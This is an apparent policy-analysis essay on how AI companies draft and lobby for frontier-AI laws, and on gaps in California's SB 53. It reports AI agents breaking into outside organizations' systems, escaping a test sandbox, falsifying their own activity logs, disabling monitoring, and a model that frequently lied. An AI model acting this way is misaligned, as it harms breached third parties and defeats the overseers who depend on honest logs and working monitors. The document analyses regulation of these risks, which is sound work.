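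## How companies draft and lobby for federal rules

In August 2026 Anthropic publicly backed the Massachusetts rule on outside evaluation. By September it was privately showing congressional offices a draft federal bill that would override such state rules. Politico published the draft on October 16. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in a policy paper from June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

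Anthropic's paper *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) shows what the company was recommending to governments before it asked Congress to act. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is another useful comparison. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

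The table's last column draws on CNA's account and the clauses Hashim (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

| Clause | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft bill (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Significant risk of catastrophe, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Imminent risk at the same level |
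| Dangers that count | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research that speeds up the other three | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes without human oversight; loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Who blocks it | An agency, perhaps only through a court | The Commerce Secretary, with court review later | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
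| Who pays evaluators | Government or a pooled fund | The developer hires them | The developer |
| License for evaluators | Worth exploring | Required | None |
| Power to write new rules | Possible, with safeguards | Broad | Almost none |
| State laws | Override only for a federal law as strong as the framework | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Similar, and also stops states from suspending models |

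### When the government could block a model

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that, under the bill, the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill only a few people. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same figures. Both proposals took the figures from California's SB 53, where they define which risks a company must write about. A threshold that is reasonable for a reporting duty may be too high for an emergency power, because officials would have to wait until they could foresee a disaster of that size and show it was imminent.

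Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The power could still have been useful in 2026, because the test is the *risk* of such harm, and a break-in that does little damage can reveal a large risk. After the Hugging Face attack, government lawyers could have argued that the same agents might soon do something far worse, though Anthropic's draft would still have required them to persuade a judge.

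The draft's list of dangers is shorter than the FRONTIER Act's. It would not cover a model that gave expert help with a nerve agent or a nuclear device, unless the model had also escaped its developer's control or carried out a cyberattack.

The requirement that a danger be imminent is a larger retreat from the June framework. Under that framework, an agency could seek a remedy when a company's own assessment, or an independent evaluator, found a "significant" risk. It could also seek one if the company had not published a required report, had hired an unqualified evaluator, or had not given the evaluator enough time or access. These failures are much easier to prove than an imminent catastrophe. A company that denied its evaluator access to its best model could lose the right to release new ones until it corrected the problem, but the reported terms of the draft contain no such power.

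Anthropic had presented its proposed blocking powers as options for policymakers to choose from, so it did not break a promise on this point in the draft. Even so, the company chose the most cautious of those options and added a condition.

### A judge or the Commerce Secretary

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model. The Secretary would begin by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally have to warn the company and let it fix the problem, but could skip this in an emergency. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it.

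The company would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most unless a final order replaced it. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. Even then, a judge could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

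A company that disobeyed would risk a penalty of up to $10 million for each day of each violation, and anyone who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to 10 years. If a new model added 5 percent to Anthropic's revenue, a month's delay would cost the company about $230 million, or just under $8 million a day, so a $10 million daily fine alone would make disobedience unprofitable. If the model added 14 percent, the delay would cost about $21 million a day, and the company would also have to fear the prison term or the court order to be deterred.

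A company would fear the power because a mistaken 45-day order would cost Anthropic about $340 million on the lower estimate, and the bill provides no compensation.

Anthropic's draft would make Commerce go to court before blocking a model. The department would have to make its own detailed case, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model. This one-sided wording would give the developer's lawyers an argument, though a judge would be unlikely to ignore that harm, since Commerce would be in court only because it expected a catastrophe.

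Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, compared the procedure to how urgent workplace dangers are handled. Mowshowitz replies that under workplace safety law an official can obtain a restraining order without first notifying the employer, so the danger stops before the employer argues its case. He thinks frontier AI needs the same sequence because some of its accidents would be irreversible.

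A rough calculation partly supports him. Suppose blocking a model costs $340 million and prevents $1 billion in damage if the alarm is genuine. Blocking is then worthwhile if the alarm is more than 34 percent likely to be genuine. If it would prevent $10 billion in damage, the threshold falls to 3.4 percent. But a ruling from a judge within two or three days would provide most of this benefit. The calculation also assumes that officials raise the alarm in good faith, which Anthropic has reason to doubt.

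Press accounts of Anthropic's draft stressed that it would forbid every other federal agency to suspend a model. That provision followed the FRONTIER Act, a bill Anthropic's critics preferred, which has a similar clause that names the President. If any part of the government restricted a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk without using the act's procedure, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue.

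### Hiring the evaluators

In June, Anthropic recommended that the government or a common industry fund pay evaluators, so that they would not depend on the companies they judged. It also suggested rating evaluators and assigning the best ones at random. The October draft lets companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own independence.

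Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expects evaluators under such a system to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The FRONTIER Act also lets developers hire their evaluators, so this incentive remains, but the act counters it through licensing. If an evaluator approved a company's safeguards and they turned out to be inadequate, the government would have to revoke the evaluator's license, unless the evaluator had identified the weakness and the company had ignored its advice. An evaluator that relied on the license for all its business would therefore have a strong reason not to be lenient. But the act also protects licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which weakens the pressure on them to be strict and leaves the license as the main check.

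The FRONTIER Act also goes further than any of the state laws by defining an acceptable level of risk. A developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Evaluators would have to apply this test at least every six months. The test sets no fixed limit on risk, so a company that expected its model to cure diseases could justify more risk than a company with a less useful model. A company that failed the test would not be fined. It would have to answer the evaluator's recommendations in writing, and the evaluator would then give an opinion on whether the answer was adequate. The Secretary could stop the model only if there were an imminent catastrophic risk.

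The FRONTIER Act's evaluations would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Anthropic's framework covers more companies, because it requires evaluation of anyone who trains a large enough model and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A laboratory that spent heavily on AI research but sold almost nothing would be exempt from the Act's evaluations but subject to the framework's.

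Anthropic's draft also improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Bullock says it has better rules on evaluators' access to information, and Hashim says it has good provisions on security and the risks of automated AI research. Cimino says the draft would require companies to report when a model breaks out of its test environment and gains access to outside systems. That requirement addresses part of Mowshowitz's complaint that the high thresholds would let an incident like the one at Hugging Face go unreported.

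### Updating the rules

AI changes quickly, so the power to revise a law's requirements may matter more than the requirements themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum standards for safety frameworks and would review them every year. Companies could no longer satisfy the law with a weak framework of their own choosing.

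The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power and revenue, which would exempt more companies, but not lower them. If more efficient methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with computing power below the threshold, only Congress could extend the law to cover it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for establishing the Under Secretary's post in a single line of its definitions and appropriating no money for the work.

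Anthropic's draft would give the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, according to Hashim. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argues that a federal law overriding state safety laws should at least be able to change over time. If Congress passed the draft and then did nothing for five years, the 2026 rules would still apply in 2031, and the states could not fill the gaps.

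### Overriding the states

In June, Anthropic said Congress should not override state law unless it enacted "a rigorous federal regime that meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, applied this test to the October draft. He found the draft weaker than the framework and in places weaker than existing state laws, so by Anthropic's standard it should not have overridden any of them. The draft's clauses on evaluators and blocking power support his finding.

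Anthropic's draft would replace state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Massachusetts could then not enforce the evaluations that Anthropic had praised in August. The draft's national evaluation rule lacks the state's safeguards on evaluators' independence, though the company could argue that a national rule is better than one state's.

The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on the same three subjects, with no end date. It would bar states from adopting *or enforcing* any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers, but it is unclear whether this covers existing laws. Hashim reads it as displacing the laws of California, New York and Illinois, while *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* reads it as stopping only new laws. Courts would have to decide, and until they did, developers could argue that the existing state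 laws no longer bound them.

Anthropic's draft goes further and would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk. Calvin, as quoted by Mowshowitz, concludes that the draft would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. For example, eight states that are suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. Calvin thinks the draft would probably take that remedy away from state courts and leave the matter to the Commerce Department and one federal court in Washington.

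### Commercial interest or fear of the government

Law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad". Hashim wrote that it reads as though Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns, and Mowshowitz largely agreed. Both stressed that the FRONTIER Act dates from July, before most of the public had heard of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. They saw no reason for a safety-minded company to propose a weaker bill after a summer of such incidents.

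Bullock was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had offered. He agreed that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but said its main weaknesses were in rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. Those are the powers that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse, so someone who took catastrophic risk seriously but distrusted the executive branch might choose to weaken them.

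Anthropic has more cause for this distrust than any competitor. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and in its prospectus Anthropic warns investors about that dispute and about a political backlash that could bring sweeping industry-wide regulation. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, and the company disabled them for everyone for more than two weeks, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*. Lau and colleagues note that the department reserved the right to reconsider when it lifted the restrictions. The FRONTIER Act would let the same department issue emergency orders.

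The disputes have not been entirely bad for business. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store in late February, at the height of the Pentagon dispute. But a company that benefits from such publicity can still fear further orders.

The two explanations predict different clauses, so they can be tested against the draft. Fear of officials explains why Anthropic wanted a judge to decide, why the judge would owe Commerce no deference, and why Commerce could not write standards. It may also explain why the draft has no license for evaluators, since a hostile administration could license only those who would do what it wanted.

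Other clauses are harder to explain this way. An industry-run common fund for paying evaluators would have given the White House no leverage over Anthropic, yet the company dropped the idea. Keeping failure to publish a required report as a ground for action would have added little official discretion, because whether a company has published is a plain question of fact. The draft would also have stripped state courts of power, though they are independent of the President and had not penalized Anthropic. Commercial interest explains all three choices, because each spares developers cost or delay.

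The framework had also suggested a better safeguard against abuse by officials. The agency could act at once against imminent dangers, but its remedy would be reversed after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would have limited the damage from both dangerous models and malicious officials. Anthropic instead chose a stricter limit on officials than was needed to address its fear of abuse.

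Commercial interest does not fully explain the draft either. The draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model, a power the framework did not clearly include, and would require evaluations that other companies had resisted in Massachusetts. Most likely, fear of the executive branch shaped the clauses on blocking and rulemaking, while commercial interest or political bargaining shaped those on evaluators and the states.

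### Anthropic's reply

Cimino himself gave the bargaining explanation in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes. He said the draft was an attempt to put the framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He added that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI law that does not constrain regulation, so a bill without preemption might never pass.

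He promised that Anthropic would revise the preemption language, which he conceded was not precise enough, to make clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He said the company was also working on stricter incident reporting and on ways to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators. The company said it was time to reconsider the risk threshold. He defended a high bar for blocking but agreed that it must not be so high that officials never use the power.

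Cimino also said that the draft would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, it would not have prevented the restriction that Anthropic faced in June, and it would protect the company from hostile officials less than its critics and defenders assumed. Politico reported that the draft explicitly bars other agencies from suspending a model, which is hard to reconcile with Cimino's account.

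Mowshowitz objected that a company circulating a bill reveals the compromise it would accept, and that lawmakers will treat that compromise as the starting point for further concessions. This is a sound account of bargaining, and it means that Anthropic's later promises matter less than the next text it gives Congress.

### Negotiations in Congress

OpenAI lobbied just as directly. In June, the day after President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit new models for voluntary review, its chief executive, Sam Altman, took the company's own blueprint for federal oversight to congressional leaders. A person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that companies were growing impatient because the states were moving faster than Congress (*AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported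 that some companies resisted the audits in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft. By September, however, OpenAI was offering qualified support for the audits in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News. A month earlier, it had asked Massachusetts not to require evaluations of its models, so its objection was at least partly to states imposing such requirements.

Semafor reported that a bipartisan group of senators was meanwhile negotiating a separate bill, and that frontier laboratories commented on its text before the public could see it. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by September 29. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a report from the political outlet Punchbowl that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold.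 Punchbowl's account needs confirmation because its sources were unnamed and participants in a failed negotiation often blame someone else.

Neither text had become law by the November elections. Two days later, Baker Botts still described Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

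### Lobbying and campaign money

Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Some of its lobbying is unrelated to safety, such as the at least $90,000 it spent in a year in California on policies that favor building data centers. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

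Much larger sums went into the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC, planned to spend $125 million in 2026 on candidates who favor lighter regulation. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited amounts if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. Leading the Future's backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

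Meta put $65 million into its own political effort and then withdrew $25 million, according to the journalist Teddy Schleifer, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz takes the withdrawal as a sign that opponents of regulation are losing ground. Meta may also have concluded that the money was not helping, or that being known for spending it was hurting the company.

These amounts are small next to the cost of the rules. A company gains from lobbying against a rule when

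*d* × *C* > *L*

where *C* is what the rule would cost the company, *d* is how much the lobbying lowers the chance that the rule passes, and *L* is the cost of the lobbying. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, a rule that caused one month's delay would cost about $230 million. Spending $20 million to oppose it would pay off if the chance of its passing fell by about 9 percentage points. If the rule caused such a delay every year, a much smaller effect would be enough. Companies may therefore spend heavily on lobbying that usually fails, and the size of their budgets is poor evidence of their power.

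### What the money bought

CSIS found that state bills close to industry practice became law while stronger ones failed. Lobbying money may explain this pattern, but it could also arise without any lobbying. Legislators know little about frontier AI, and the companies' own frameworks give them a ready model that is hard to call unworkable. Modest bills also provoke less opposition from all sides. And a company that can see which bill will pass has reason to endorse it, which makes the company look influential afterward.

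Research on other industries is another reason for caution. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy disputes in Washington for their 2009 book *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They found only a weak link between each side's resources and the result, and a strong advantage for the side defending the existing rules.

Frontier AI fits that account fairly well. Companies have had more success stopping and weakening bills than passing their own. SB 1047 failed after OpenAI, Google and Meta objected, and SB 53 lost its audit requirement while trade groups were lobbying against the bill. But OpenAI could not get its liability shield through the Illinois legislature. Republican efforts to override the state laws quickly had lost momentum by June 2026, according to Semafor, even though much of the industry wanted a single federal standard. The Massachusetts Senate voted for evaluations of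 the models themselves.

Company influence is easiest to establish when a specific change can be traced to a specific request. SB 1047 is the clearest case because its author revised it partly on Anthropic's advice and dropped a proposed oversight body. The motive and sequence of events are consistent with company influence on the removal of the audit from SB 53, but there is no comparable record of who asked for what.

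Much of this influence depends on companies talking to legislators before anyone else can read the text. Anthropic's draft had circulated since about September without public objection. Politico published it on a Friday, and by Monday the company had promised to rewrite the preemption clause.

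## How a company can obey the law and still miss its safety aim

Congress can see how a disclosure law performs by looking at California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. That year, AI agents entered several outside organizations' systems without permission, and none of the known cases triggered the law's duty to report. The developers may have obeyed every provision. The gap between obeying the law and meeting its safety aim comes partly from how legislators wrote the law and partly from how companies interpret it and their own frameworks.

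### Standards that the company writes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to follow a safety framework but sets no particular standard for its contents. A developer only has to explain "whether and how" it deals with catastrophic risks, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee put it. ARI, an advocacy group, points out that a company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant, in which case doing essentially nothing would comply with the law.

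No large American developer has gone that far, but Anthropic separated its legal duties from its main safety policy. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher, who writes from the side of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety promises, says this document is much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, so in February 2026 Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without breaking the law. It probably didn't even have to justify the change publicly, because SB 53 requires a justification only for changes to the compliance framework.

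This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument for SB 53, that a mandate would stop companies from abandoning their commitments. A company can reasonably defend keeping two documents. If it could be fined for breaking any promise in its safety policy, its lawyers would probably cut the ambitious ones, and outsiders would learn less about what it intends. But the law then enforces only the document with less in it. Gallagher expects that an auditor would pass Anthropic on its compliance framework because it is so easy to satisfy.

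A company can also change the framework that SB 53 requires without anyone's approval, and has 30 days to publish the change. Suppose a new model fails a test that the framework requires it to pass. The company could drop the test, release the model the next day and publish the new framework almost a month later. SB 53 doesn't clearly forbid this, as long as the report the company publishes with the model is truthful.

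### Disclosure without a required level of safety

A company can disclose a danger honestly and in detail without reducing it. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Publishing these findings was useful, and OpenAI may have fixed the faults at once. But SB 53 would not have required it to fix them, or to stop using the agents in the meantime, unless OpenAI's own framework did.

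ARI notes that if a company discovers that a model already on sale poses a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 does not require it to reduce that risk either. The European Union's AI Act does, which is the largest difference between the two laws.

### Models that only the company uses

SB 53 requires a company to publish a report on a model when it makes the model available to a third party. A model that only the company's own staff and systems use needs no public report, however capable it is. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the company's assessments of the risks from internal use, but the public cannot see them, and only office staff with a specific need may read them.

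The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that the company had not released, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish anything about the unreleased model before the attack, even though it was one of the most capable in existence.

In August, OpenAI asked California to close this gap by extending the law to models in training or evaluation, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had left its isolated test environment and posted to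 GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The proposed definition is so narrow that it might not have covered this escape if the model compromised nobody's confidential information, even though such escapes make more serious incidents possible.

In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI calls for monitoring and stronger security during development. Unless legislators also required companies to report what they found through monitoring, officials would still depend on them to volunteer the results. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who has criticized OpenAI's record on the law, welcomed the request anyway. He said the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

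### Yearly audits and monthly models

Illinois will require an audit once a year. If a company spreads its releases evenly, the average model released that year is six months old when the audit period ends, and the auditor writes the report after that. The Massachusetts Senate approved evaluations every 120 days, which would cut the average age to two months.

A model can change a lot between reviews, as a case at Google shows. In its framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on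 Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation.

Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which would mean that the public used a frontier model for seven days before Google announced it. The timing suggests this but does not prove it, and a high score on reasoning puzzles is not evidence that a model is dangerous. An annual auditor could establish which model customers had been using, but by then the model might be several versions out of date, and any harm it caused that week would already have happened.

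### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a framework

The best-documented dispute over a framework's wording began in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. In its safety report, however, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold.

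A High rating in cybersecurity requires extra safeguards, including some that make it harder for the model itself to deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Gallagher adds that OpenAI writes of "activating" the associated safeguards in the introduction to its safety report, but acknowledges on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

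OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that combine high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.3-Codex, and its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, judged that the model lacked long-range autonomy. But OpenAI conceded that it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on substitute tests.

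Calvin, Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI safety researcher Steven Adler all read the framework and found it unambiguous. The Midas Project also disputed the facts, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release, but OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report released with the model.

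If the allegation is right, SB 53 could penalize OpenAI for failing to comply with its own framework or for making a materially false or misleading statement about compliance. The second penalty doesn't apply if the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI's open discussion of the problem on page 29 would help it defend against that charge.

The first charge depends on what the framework means, and SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear one. American courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. If they did the same with safety frameworks, companies would have good reason to write them precisely. But courts are also reluctant to penalize a defendant under an unclear rule, and a company might benefit from that reluctance even though it wrote the rule.

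OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding a sentence about autonomy to its framework before the release. It would then have plainly complied while selling the same model with the same safeguards. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it until the company changes it.

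In OpenAI's defense, it gave the model a High rating as a precaution, without proof that the model warranted it. If prosecutors punish companies for missing a duty that a cautious rating triggered, companies will wait for proof before they assign the rating. A well-drafted rule would make companies more willing to be cautious, for example by giving them a fixed period to add the remaining safeguards while they limit access to the model.

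California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not announced a penalty or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February his office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later Bonta was setting up an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), but the case he discussed concerned sexualized images made by xAI's chatbot.

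xAI had interpreted its own rules more boldly in 2025, before SB 53 applied. When it exceeded its 50 percent limit on lying, with a model called Grok Code Fast 1 that lied 71.9 percent of the time, it explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, according to Gallagher. Coding models often act on a computer with little supervision, so they are a strange place to tolerate dishonesty.

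### The break-ins of 2026

Three of SB 53's four categories of reportable incident apply only after serious harm has happened. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The table applies these categories to the year's known break-ins. Its entries on health databases come from the attorney general's allegations and OpenAI's reply, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The German case comes from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Confidential reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company filed one voluntarily.

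| Incident | Did SB 53 require a report? | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face (July) | No, according to a state official, though the deception category is arguable | Announced it on July 21; says it contacted law enforcement |
| OpenAI agents allegedly entered government databases holding health information | Apparently not, without a death, an injury or a catastrophic loss | Says it notified affected organizations |
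| Anthropic's Claude models entered three outside organizations | No, according to Mission Local | Announced it in July |
| Agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website (May) | No, according to Mission Local | Undisclosed until Reuters reported it |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, so it seems to have been more than a routine cybersecurity incident.

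Snow's conclusion is easy to defend for three of the four categories, because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category is harder to dismiss. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to that category, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so it is narrower than KQED's report that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. According to Mission Local, which cites METR's investigation, the agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, and a prosecutor could argue that this is not a test of whether a model will deceive its developer, so OpenAI owed the state a report. OpenAI could answer that the deception was a by-product of the test, or that it did not materially raise the risk of catastrophe. SB 53 lets the company make that judgment first.

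If the law had applied, OpenAI would have met the deadline. It went public five days after Hugging Face did, within the 15 days that California allows. But the deadline runs from the day a developer *discovers* an incident, and OpenAI says it learned of this one from its victim. A company with weak monitoring will discover fewer incidents and discover them later, so it will have less to report than a careful competitor. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. SB 53 does not specify how much a company must know before it has "discovered" an incident.

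Anthropic's disclosure took longer. Its break-ins dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the company announced them at the end of July. Under the same rule, a three-month delay would have been lawful even for a reportable incident if Anthropic discovered the break-ins only in July.

California requires a hacked organization to disclose that people's data was stolen. A company whose AI carried out the theft has no equivalent duty to the public, and the hacked organization may not know whose AI it was.

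#### Disclosure on the company's terms

Because the reports were voluntary, the companies could decide what outsiders would learn. OpenAI did more than SB 53 required by letting METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate the Hugging Face attack. But it limited the investigation to an 18-day period beginning June 26, although the first irregular activity dated from May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had investigated and repaired the failures. Calvin thought their report was good but noted that it hardly covered OpenAI's failures as an organization.

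California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, issued a subpoena and sued OpenAI on November 16. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it misled the public about its precautions. He wants a judge to order the company to make changes and give up profits from these practices. Either remedy could cost OpenAI far more than an SB 53 fine.

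OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company points to the technical and independent reports it has published. The court has not yet tested any of the allegations.

Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If this is accurate, a broader reporting duty would have automatically given the state information that it could not get by subpoena.

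### The case against SB 53 as a model

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI, on a four-level scale. SB 53 did not reach the top level on any of them.

| Rating | Principles | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 2, partial | Security, transparency, cooperation | No required attempts to break a model's safeguards; no check that readers understand what companies publish; no duty to join an information-sharing body |
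| 1, vague | Safety, accountability, governance, human-centered design, reliability | No ban on dangerous releases; no audit; no dedicated regulator; no required means of shutdown; no continuous testing |
| 0, absent | Data stewardship, explainability | Nothing on the source or quality of training data, or on explaining a model's reasoning |

The analysis concludes that SB 53 requires developers to disclose their intentions, while the analysis's principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. It also concludes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have scored higher on safety, accountability and governance.

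Some of the ratings cover issues that SB 53 was not meant to address. Rules on intellectual property in training data, for instance, would do little to prevent a catastrophe, and another California law already requires developers to publish documentation about their training data. The low scores for safety and accountability matter more because they concern the law's purpose.

ARI finds that, as a federal law, SB 53 would lack a way to verify that companies keep their promises, a minimum standard for those promises, a way to update the rules, and emergency powers. Without verification, enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Both known disputes fit this description, since a watchdog raised the GPT-5.3-Codex case and Hugging Face detected the intruders in its own systems.

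ARI's point about updating the rules applies to Congress but not to California, where the legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can fix a bad definition in the next session. Congress may take years to make even a change that everyone supports. If it copied a weak state law into a federal statute that overrides the states, the law could stay weak for a decade.

Compute thresholds are an obvious candidate for revision. If a model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations broke into a hospital's systems and a patient died, SB 53 would encourage its developer to report the incident but would not require it. The legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the act's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

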